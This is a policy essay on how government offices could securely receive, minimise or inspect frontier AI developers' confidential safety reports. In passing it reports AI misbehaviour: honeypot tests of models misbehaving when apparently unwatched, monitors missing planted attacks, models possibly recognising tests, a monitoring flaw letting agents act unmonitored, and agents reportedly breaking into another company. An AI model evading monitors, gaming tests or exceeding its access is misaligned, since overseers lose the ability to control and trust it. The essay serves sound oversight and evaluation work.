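| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, separate suppliers, hardened buildings |

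The levels summarise expert judgement about which defences should defeat which attackers. Nobody has tested them by counting break-ins at offices of each level, and even level 5 means only that an office could plausibly withstand most attacks of that kind.

A secret is only as safe as its least secure holder. If a developer at level 4 reports to an office at level 2, a criminal gang with ten members and $1 million can attack the office instead of the developer. Reporting adds little danger if the developer is at level 2 and the office is at level 4. No AI company had reached level 3 in September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), so an office that had reached it would have been safer than any company reporting to it. Companies have had two years to improve since then, and an office can't assume their security is still that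 weak. Because it holds several companies' secrets, it should be at least as secure as the most secure of them.

The office's one advantage over the companies is that strict security would disrupt its work much less. Strict security hampers a developer because its researchers need to exchange ideas all day, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to change how such companies work. A receiving office has perhaps 15 readers, who don't build models and can do much of their work in one locked room.

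### What protection against a capable state would cost

An office that expects a foreign intelligence service to target it needs level 4 at least. Its staff would report their close relationships, accept limits on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays. During those holidays, a colleague covering their work might notice something odd. The office's rooms would block radio signals and muffle conversation. At level 5, staff could not handle the most sensitive material from home, and the office might need living quarters on site. Construction, official approval of the building and background checks can take years, so a government that wants such an office in 2029 should already be planning it.

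In the RAND study, several experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and signal-blocking walls were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states. Shared standards for level 5 are new. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first version and covers AI data centres, which are very different from an office full of documents.

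The coordinator's $8 million would not pay for all this. Salaries and related costs, at $400,000 a person, take $6 million, and outreach and training take another $500,000. The remaining $1.5 million has to cover all technology, including the reporting system. The budget has no separate line for a shielded room, background checks or an outside audit, although the proposal says the office would need extremely strong security.

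Watching the network day and night would take about five people for a single desk, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,800 of them. At the proposal's rate, those five would cost $2 million, more than the whole technology budget. They would also make up a third of the staff, and none of them would read reports. An attacker at level 4 can spend $10 million on one operation, which is more than the office spends in a year.

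That comparison is a little unfair, because the office could use its host's guards, buildings and network monitoring. Inside a well-equipped agency, $8 million might be enough for level 3, though it would not build a level 4 office from nothing. The shortage reflects priorities more than affordability. Even at five times the budget, an office handling 1,000 reports would spend $40,000 on each, far less than the damage that one successful attack on a power grid could do.

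Current federal plans leave funding unsettled. Executive Order 14409 depends on money that Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Staff may be harder to find than money. Defense One (2026) reported that the government's Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber specialists, had brought in only ten people by late May.

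### Which agency should host it

How much of that security the office would have to build itself depends on which agency hosts it. The ratings below are judgements based on what each agency already does, since none has published an independent test of how well it would protect AI companies' reports.

| Host | Security | Expertise | Trust among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Uncertain; can run tests in classified settings | Strong on testing AI models | Fairly high, though its future is unsettled |
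| CISA | Experienced in handling reports of cyber threats | Strong on software flaws, weaker on AI | Moderate; works closely with private firms |
| NSA | Probably the strongest | Strong on cyberattacks | Mixed, because it is an intelligence agency |
| Energy Department laboratory | Strong, with classified test facilities | Strong on nuclear weapons, with some AI testing | Moderate; has research partnerships with industry |

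CAISI is the easiest choice for companies to accept. It belongs to NIST, which doesn't regulate anyone, and the Commerce Department has made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that when Microsoft signed its agreement in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that well-designed tests help the company stay ahead of risks. Her statement was for a joint announcement, so it is little evidence of whether Microsoft's security staff trust CAISI's computers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes a more encouraging project, which CAISI began in March with the nonprofit OpenMined to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. CAISI's main weaknesses are its small budget and uncertain legal status, so a company can't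 be sure who will hold its files in five years.

The NSA already has vetted staff and classified networks, but its central role under the June order is a problem. Sharing a model is voluntary, but companies can't opt out of the NSA's classified benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on each model. Companies may also wonder whether an agency that breaks into foreign computers would rather use a newly reported flaw than help repair it.

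Another criticism is that the NSA both writes and judges the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency could catch its errors. The article recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The same qualities would make them well suited to auditing a receiving office or housing one.

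No single agency is the best host on every count, but one could supply the office's readers and another its building. CAISI's staff could read the reports inside an Energy Department laboratory, on its isolated network, while the NSA tested the defences without opening the files. Companies would deal with people they already know, and the government would not have to build a new secure site. A written rule would have to bar the laboratory's own scientists from reading the reports, or the number of readers would grow with every partner. Britain has taken a simpler course by giving the testing job to its AI Security Institute, which is much better funded than CAISI. Microsoft has also signed a testing agreement with the institute.

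### Does one store attract attackers?

Critics fairly object that a central office would put all the reports worth stealing in one place. Supporters reply that reports will circulate within government anyway, and that several agencies with copies are harder to guard than one.

To test that reply, suppose companies file 500 reports, and each office that holds them has a 0.5% chance a year of a break-in that exposes everything it has.

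| Arrangement | Average number of reports exposed per year | Most that one break-in could expose |
|---|---|---|
| One office holds all 500 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Five offices each hold all 500 | About 12 | 500 |
| Five offices each hold a different 100 | 2.5 | 100 |

The central office is much safer than five full sets of copies. Even if its prominence attracted more attackers, a break-in would have to become almost five times as likely before it did as badly. The reply doesn't work against the last arrangement, which resembles Kolt and colleagues' plan to send each kind of report to a specialist agency, because dividing the reports limits the damage from any one break-in without creating extra copies.

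If the reports were divided among five small offices, those offices would probably be less secure than one large one. Splitting the coordinator's budget five ways would give each office $1.6 million, enough for four employees and nothing else. If the chance of a break-in at each office rose to 2%, the average loss would be ten reports a year instead of 2.5.

A central office can get much of the same benefit by dividing up the reports it holds. It could encrypt each company's reports with a different key and give each set different readers, so that an intruder who got into one set couldn't read the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this separation at level 4. At level 5, they also bar anyone with access to one of the most sensitive compartments from entering another. That rule would prevent officials from comparing companies' full reports, which is one of the main reasons for having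 the office. A practical compromise is to let a few analysts see every company's test scores and incident summaries, and to keep the detailed evidence in separate compartments.

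## The case for leaving the secrets with the company

Compartments limit what an intruder can steal from a government office, but any secret the office holds could still leak. Some people would therefore leave most sensitive material with the developer. Officials would ask narrower questions and, when a short answer was not enough, examine the evidence on the company's premises.

Companies cannot check an office's security, but a developer that sends only a handful of numbers has little to lose if the office is badly defended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) applies similar reasoning to public disclosure. Anthropic wants to account for its safety decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun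 letting outsiders study the material inside the company and report their conclusions.

### Asking for less

Minimisation starts from the decision an official has to make. An official deciding whether to warn electricity companies, for example, may need only a yes or no. The official and the company agree on a set of cyberattack tasks, and the company reports only whether its model completed more than half of them.

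However, a yes-or-no answer hides how close the model came to the line. Scores of 5% and 49% produce the same answer, even though a model at 49% has almost reached it. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, since each well-chosen one can halve the remaining possibilities. Ten of them would narrow a score between 0 and 100 to within a tenth of a point, so an office that collects only yes-or-no answers also has to limit how many questions it asks.

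A range gives the official more information. A company might report that between 10 and 50 people can copy its model weights. The range is narrow enough if the official would make the same decision at either end.

For harder judgements, the company can send a summary and keep the evidence available for inspection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, worked roughly this way when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They tried to mark each place where their conclusions relied on unpublished evidence. Readers therefore know that someone outside the company checked the removed passages, but don't learn what those passages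 contain.

A company that keeps the evidence could alter it before an inspector arrives. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, guards against this. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. The company sends the string to the official today and keeps the document. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the document. A year later an inspector applies the formula to the document, and if the strings match, the company has not changed it.

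If a file contains only the word "passed" or "failed", anyone can calculate the fingerprint of each word and see which one the company sent. Adding a long random number to the file first prevents this. A fingerprint also shows only that a record is unaltered, so a record that was false from the start will pass the check. The fingerprint is useless if the company loses the document, so the rules must require the company to keep the document and penalise the company if it is missing.

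### A full report and its reduced version

Minimisation is hard for models that a company uses only internally, because even their existence may be secret. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and a rival would have valued an accurate report on it during that time.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what such a report should cover. It covers two dangers, that the model may cause harm on its own initiative and that an employee may misuse or steal it. It breaks each danger down into means (the ability to cause harm), motive (the inclination to do so) and opportunity (the chance to do so undetected, given the safeguards).

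The table below applies their list to an invented company whose unreleased model writes much of its software. The figures are illustrative.

| Indicator | Full report | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Model: means | Scores on every coding and AI-research test, with the prompts and tools used | Beats the company's best public model by 10 to 20 points on an agreed coding test |
| Model: motive | Transcripts of 2,000 "honeypot" tests, in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave | Misbehaved in 3 of 2,000 tests; fingerprint of the transcripts |
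| Model: opportunity | Every system the model can change, the design of the software that monitors it, and the attacks this software missed | About 100,000 tasks a month, some without human review; monitor caught 90–95% of planted attacks |
| Employee: means | Full results of tests on biological, chemical and cyber weapons | No significant help beyond that of public models |
| Employee: motive | Vetting procedures and a description of each security violation | Vets everyone who can copy the weights; 1 to 5 violations this quarter |
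| Employee: opportunity | Access rules, staff lists and the controls against copying | 10 to 50 people can copy the weights; 50 to 200 can use a version without safeguards |

An official can use the right-hand column without knowing how the monitor works. If the model misbehaves in real work as often as in the tests, 100,000 tasks a month would produce about 150 incidents. The monitor would miss 5% to 10% of them, or roughly 8 to 15. The official might find that tolerable for minor coding work but unacceptable for the code that protects the weights, and could ask the company to have people review all changes to that code. If the company had reported that the monitor catches 80–100% of incidents, the estimate would have been zero to 30 missed, which is much less useful.

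The small number of failures is a bigger source of error than the ranges. With only three failures in 2,000 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. Running more tests would reduce this uncertainty, but reading the transcripts would not. The transcripts would instead help an inspector judge whether the model had recognised the tests as tests and behaved better than usual. The inspector would also want to check whether the planted attacks were too easy to catch.

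Delaney and colleagues want regulators to receive reports that are as complete as reasonably possible, rather than the reduced version. They object to withholding important safety information from a regulator with proper legal authority solely because it is confidential. They would put the details of defences against insiders in a separate confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use them as a guide. They also advise companies editing public summaries to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read them.

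Two of their rules would improve the reduced version. A company should explain each omission, because otherwise an official can't tell whether a missing result is being protected or nobody ran the test. It should also update the report within 14 days if its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. Answers about what a model cannot do are the most likely to go out of date, because models keep improving.

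### Bringing the official to the evidence

The simplest form of inspection in place is a reading room. The official leaves phones outside, reads documents on a company computer with no internet connection, and takes away only notes that both sides have checked. This suits a fixed set of documents, such as the honeypot transcripts.

Officials can also run tests on the company's own systems. In a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They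 found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

This is good evidence that visitors can find serious faults without taking copies away. But the visitors also created a new sensitive document, a 61-page report that went to OpenAI while the public got a broad summary. If officials had done the work, their office would have had to leave the report with the company or guard it as carefully as any other sensitive document.

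The findings from a visit can also go out of date. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can change internal models continuously, retraining them and connecting them to new systems, while most rules are written for a finished product that can be assessed once. An examiner with a permanent desk at the company, as bank supervisors already have at banks, would see these changes as they happened.

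Resident examiners are expensive, however. Placing six at each of the five largest American developers, 30 in all, would cost $12 million a year at the $400,000 a person assumed in the coordinator proposal. That is more than CAISI's whole budget. The examiners would also need enough expertise to notice what a company had left out. The money saved on secure buildings would therefore go to hiring skilled people, who are harder to find.

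### Tests in which neither side shows its material

Sometimes the official has secrets too. Questions about nuclear weapons may draw on classified knowledge, and a company that saw the questions in advance could train its model to give harmless answers to them. A secure enclave lets the official's test and the company's model meet without either side seeing the other's material. It is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that in principle even the owner of the machine can't read it. A test would run as follows:

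1. The official and the company agree on a short program that will run the test and release only the final score. Both read its code.
2. The company loads the program into an enclave on one of its servers.
3. The processor calculates the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The official's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If the company had added a line that saved the questions, the two would differ.
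4. The official encrypts the questions and the company encrypts the weights, each in a way that only this enclave can undo.
5. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
6. The program sends out the score and a fingerprint of the weights, then erases everything else.

The company needs recent chips that support enclaves, including the graphics processors that run large models. The encryption usually slows a test only modestly. Preparing the test takes more effort, because engineers on both sides have to check the program line by line for errors that could expose the questions or the weights. A very large model runs on many chips, so the engineers must also protect the links between them.

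Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone with physical access to the server can attack the chip. Researchers have extracted secret keys from chips of this kind with inexpensive equipment. This is a serious problem when the company being tested owns the machine. A neutral site with guards from both sides would help, but the company would then have to send its encrypted weights there.

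An enclave also cannot show that the company submitted the right model. The company might load a safer version than the one its staff use, so an inspector would still have to compare the fingerprint from the test with that of the weights on the company's working servers. The method suits fixed questions whose answers a program can mark, but a human tester who wants to try a new attack after each reply has to see the replies, which reveal something about the model.

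Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. Suppose three developers are willing to tell an official how many successful attacks they suffered in total, but not how many each suffered. Their numbers are 12, 5 and 8. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. The developer with 12 might use 30, −25 and 7. Each developer then adds up the three parts it holds and sends the result to the official. The three results sum to 25, the correct total, and no developer has seen another's number.

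Addition is easy this way, but multiplication requires the parties to exchange more messages. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces, so testing a leading model under full cryptographic protection would be many times slower and more expensive than testing it in an enclave. For now, cryptography is better suited to totals, fingerprints and other small calculations.

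The US government has started research on this through CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, which writes free software for computing on data that different organisations hold. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (27 March 2026) covers cases in which the model or the test questions must stay confidential as well as the data. The partners will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Typically, the researcher writes code using invented sample data, the data's owner reads the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result.

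That protects the company better than the official, because a company that approves the code can learn a lot about the test. Protecting both sides would also take an enclave or something similar. NIST's announcement includes no trial results and doesn't specify any hardware. Its examples of what the work might measure are effects on jobs and productivity, which are less sensitive than weapons knowledge. The findings will inform voluntary standards, so the agreement does not yet give developers a new way to report.

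### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have been quicker to let in outside evaluators than to set up enclaves. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

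Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

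Newer partners get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study narrow questions and need approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is another early partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

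OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can use some of the resources its researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code and training data, according to the terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, cooling-off periods and a period for responsible disclosure before publication.

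| Assessor | Task and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access much like that of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine controls | Agreed models and periods only; OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
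| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

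Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Under a rule quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

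The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually detailed. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. For a government, the main gap is that the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and not to officials. The assessors are private organisations, and an official who reads only the public version learns nothing about the unreleased model they examined. A law could close much of this gap by letting a few officials read the unredacted report on OpenAI's premises.

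### Can the company hide what matters?

Critics point out that a company that hosts its inspectors also chooses what they see. When OpenAI announced its programme, several researchers complained that it fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read the staff's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). By early December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes' *Apollo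 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

An earlier investigation shows how this can go wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, researchers from METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports. OpenAI may not have withheld anything deliberately, but less expert visitors might have missed the gaps. There was also too much material for three people to read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

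Random selection would weaken the company's control over what an inspector sees. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts and 2% of them show a serious problem. An inspector who picks 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. If the company picks the 150, the chance could be zero. The company should send a fingerprint of every transcript as it creates the record, before it knows which ones the inspector will choose, so that it can't remove or edit one unnoticed. It could still fail to record a transcript at all. The best defence against that is to let the inspector choose which staff to interview and to give those staff legal protection for what they say.

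Inspectors' dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to remove. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. An official with a legal right of entry doesn't need to be invited back. Inspection at the company would therefore work better if the law required it, and would probably find more than the voluntary programmes of late 2026 suggest.

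### What inspectors remember

Inspectors who take no copies can still remember what they saw. Anthropic and OpenAI worried during negotiations that embedded staff could carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, because METR now has projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI and few people can do this work.

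A remembered secret usually does less damage than a stolen file, because an inspector may recall the main idea of a training method but not thousands of lines of code. Keeping teams separate and making inspectors wait before they join a competitor reduce the danger further. Withholding the most valuable material reduces it most, but also limits inspectors' understanding most, since they may need what a company regards as a trade secret to judge a risk. Anthropic's approach to architecture, keeping it closed unless the stakes justify opening it, is a sensible compromise for methods. But the company still decides when the stakes are high enough, and under a legal scheme someone else should be able to overrule it.

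### When there is no time to visit

Inspection in place is weakest in an emergency, when officials with their own copies could act at once. Even if the company grants access immediately, the only inspector who understands the system may be on another continent. The Hugging Face investigation took three visits to get a reasonably full set of transcripts, even though the company was cooperating. Officials trying to stop an attack in progress couldn't wait that long.

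An encrypted copy would shorten the delay. The company would encrypt its test evidence and incident logs, deposit the file with the receiving office, and split the key into three parts, one each for itself, a judge and the office. Any two parts would open the file, so the judge and the office could open it in an emergency without the company. A thief who stole the file and the office's part still couldn't read it. The company would have to replace the file regularly, and the office would have to practise opening it so that any forgotten key part was discovered before an emergency.

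Even a locked copy is too slow for some purposes. Warnings of dangerous capabilities and first notices of incidents have to reach the office immediately and in readable form, because officials can't ask a judge to unlock the file on a danger they don't know about. These warnings and notices can be short. The full transcripts can stay in the locked file, and training methods and weights can stay with the company.

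## The case for publishing more and keeping less secret

Advocates of openness think that much of what developers call confidential never needed protection. They would publish it, since information that is already public cannot be leaked, and concentrate security on the few secrets whose loss would do real damage.

### Why companies claim too much

Marking a document confidential has almost no downside for a company. If its lawyers leave a secret unmarked, the company may lose it for good and the lawyers will get the blame. Marking too much instead harms outsiders, who never learn what they missed. Careful staff will therefore mark anything doubtful as confidential, even at a company with nothing to hide.

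A company that wants to hide a poor test result has another reason to claim confidentiality, and if the same report describes a valuable training method, one claim covers both. But learning that a competitor's staff ignored a warning wouldn't help a rival build a better model, and neither would learning the competitor's rules for employees or its procedure for handling accidents.

Publishing such material would make the rest easier to guard. The coordinator described earlier would spend $8 million a year on up to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 each. If 800 of those could be public, the same budget would provide $40,000 for each of the other 200. The gain would be smaller than that suggests, because a shielded room costs the same however many files it holds. But fewer people would need to read the confidential files, and people who seldom see a "confidential" label are more likely to respect it.

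Secrecy can also suit both the companies and the government. Suppose government testers find that a model will help plan a cyberattack, but the company releases it anyway and officials do nothing. The company and the officials would have to explain themselves if the finding were public, but if it stays secret, voters can't tell this case from one in which the tests found nothing wrong.

### Fifteen questions about models used in-house

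The most detailed attempt to sort information into public and private concerns the models that companies use internally, which outsiders know least about. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose 15 questions for developers to answer about any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it.

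The table shows who would see the answers. The researchers often give one rule for a group of questions, so some rows apply a group's rule to a single question.

| Question | For the public | For regulators or trusted outsiders only |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a variant of a public one? | The answer, after a short delay | The answer straight away |
| How does it score on public tests of coding and AI research? | Scores at each major update, or every 90 days | Nothing more |
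| What share of in-house AI use goes to internal models? | A rounded or adjusted figure | Exact figures, such as processor hours |
| How far do its abilities differ from those of public models? | A broad description | Details that reveal research plans |
| What tasks does it do? | General types, such as coding | The stages of training it works on |
| How long does it work unsteered? | A summary | How much freedom it has in each task |
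| What share of changes to training systems do human experts review, and how? | The share and the method | Data that reveal gaps in oversight |
| What safeguards apply? | How training shapes its behaviour; a general account of monitoring | The design of the monitoring software |
| How has the company tried to defeat its own safeguards? | A redacted summary | The weaknesses it found |
| How does it score on tests for misbehaviour? | A summary | Details that expose a weakness |
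| Which uses are forbidden? | A summary | Sensitive details |
| What rules and reporting channels do staff have? | The main policies | Sensitive details |
| Which behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond? | A summary | The full answer |
| How does it review its practices? | A summary | Details of audits |
| Who can use the model? | A rough number and their seniority | Which employees |

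Charnock and colleagues judge most of the risks manageable, partly because companies already publish similar facts. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug training runs. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview, including its leap in cyber skills, before releasing the model. For more sensitive answers, Charnock and colleagues rely on delay, summaries and the secure file transfers that auditors already use. They add that the European Code and the state laws require companies to give regulators much of this information anyway.

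The remaining concern is mostly embarrassment. A summary can spare a company bad headlines, but the full answer may still alarm a regulator. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies benefit from finding problems early. Some executives will disagree, but embarrassment alone is a poor reason for secrecy.

Two objections to openness are harder to dismiss. A company that must publish whatever it finds may search less thoroughly for faults, so the researchers would let outside reviewers keep some findings confidential. And if one company reveals that it is moving much more computing power to internal research, its rivals may speed up their own research. That would harm the public more than the company, so the company has little reason to raise this concern.

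Developers unwilling to answer every question could start with four that the researchers chose for their high value and low burden. These cover the behaviours the company watches for, the gap between internal and public models, safeguards, and human review of changes to training systems.

A weakness of Charnock and colleagues' proposal is that, until the risks are clearer, it would let each company decide what to publish and what to send privately, though companies are the most tempted to keep too much secret. Outsiders would also struggle to check what companies report. The researchers think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This is optimistic, because Kwon and Casper found that state regulators have no independent way to compare the record with the facts. Inspectors therefore need to be able to check what companies publish.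 METR took a step in that direction in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it assess their most capable internal models.

### Secrecy claims under the EU AI Act

A company's secrecy claims can hold up regulators as well as the public. Gauci, the managing partner of a Maltese law firm, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the EU AI Act's confidentiality article could reduce the Act's transparency duties to a formality. Gauci objects that regulators may demand only what is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can call something a trade secret with little evidence. If the company then blacks out a document or refuses to supply it, the regulator may have to win a legal dispute before it can see the information, and a long delay has much the same effect as a refusal when the model will be obsolete in a year.

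The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar tactic in February 2025. The credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had cited trade secrets when a person asked how its automated system had scored them. The judges ruled that a court or supervisory authority must weigh such a claim against the person's interests in each case, and that the company owes the person an intelligible explanation however complex the algorithm is. The ruling interprets data-protection law, so it doesn't decide what a frontier developer owes the European AI Office. But it would be odd to let a company rule on its own secrecy claim when a regulator asks for information, given that it can't do so when an individual asks.

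Gauci proposes giving a company 30 days to show what specific harm disclosure would cause. If it failed, the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting. He would also ban blanket refusals. He wrote in July 2025, a year before enforcement was due to begin, so his argument rests on the wording of the law and not on a record of obstruction. He also accepts that publication can help rivals copy a product. His remedies mostly give regulators better confidential access, so they support the charge that companies overclaim secrecy but not the wider call to publish.

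### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI had been publishing some of its evaluations, including reports in September 2025 and May 2026 on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, US officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the pause would withhold its findings from the public but not from the government.

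Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", although that wording left officials free to publish nothing. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models by exposing serious security weaknesses. Budd wanted the results published even though he shared the administration's security concerns. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models.

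CAISI was still not publishing in early November, the Associated Press reported. The framework had been complete for three months by then, and members of Congress had been asking since August why publication had paused. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. Publishing the reports would help show who was right, because outsiders could compare CAISI's results with their own tests.

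Car safety testing offers a model for publishing results without revealing company secrets. As the Associated Press noted, federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Buyers learn how well a car protects them, and the manufacturer keeps its designs secret. However, a report on an AI model's knowledge of weapons is riskier to publish than a crash-test score, because it might help someone extract that knowledge.

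### What a published finding gives an attacker

That danger was reportedly the background to the June instruction. Officials worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The worry is sound for some findings. For example, a report might show that a model broke into a certain industrial controller in 40 of 100 attempts once testers had divided the job into small, innocent-looking steps. If that report were published, an attacker would learn which model to use, which equipment to target and how to get past the model's refusals, and the disclosure could not be undone.

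Most of the harm in that example comes from the details. An attacker would learn little more from a report that the model completed 40% of an agreed set of attack tasks, and that its developer has since strengthened the safeguards, than from companies' own announcements. The DeepSeek reports concerned models that anyone could download, so a skilled attacker could have run the tests independently, while a small business choosing software probably could not have.

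Officials could therefore publish most scores promptly, hold back each weakness until someone has fixed it, and never release the prompts. They would need an exception for any score that reveals a danger by itself, such as the first evidence that a widely available model can design a dangerous virus. They should withhold even the score in that case until safeguards are in place. This reasoning supports delaying or editing some reports, but not stopping all of them for months.

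### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The federal testing framework is also secret, but it contains rules instead of findings. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving. A White House spokesperson said the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

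In the Daily Signal's follow-up to the Axios story, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Developers could use the test questions to cheat, but not details such as how long the government keeps a model or who has to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

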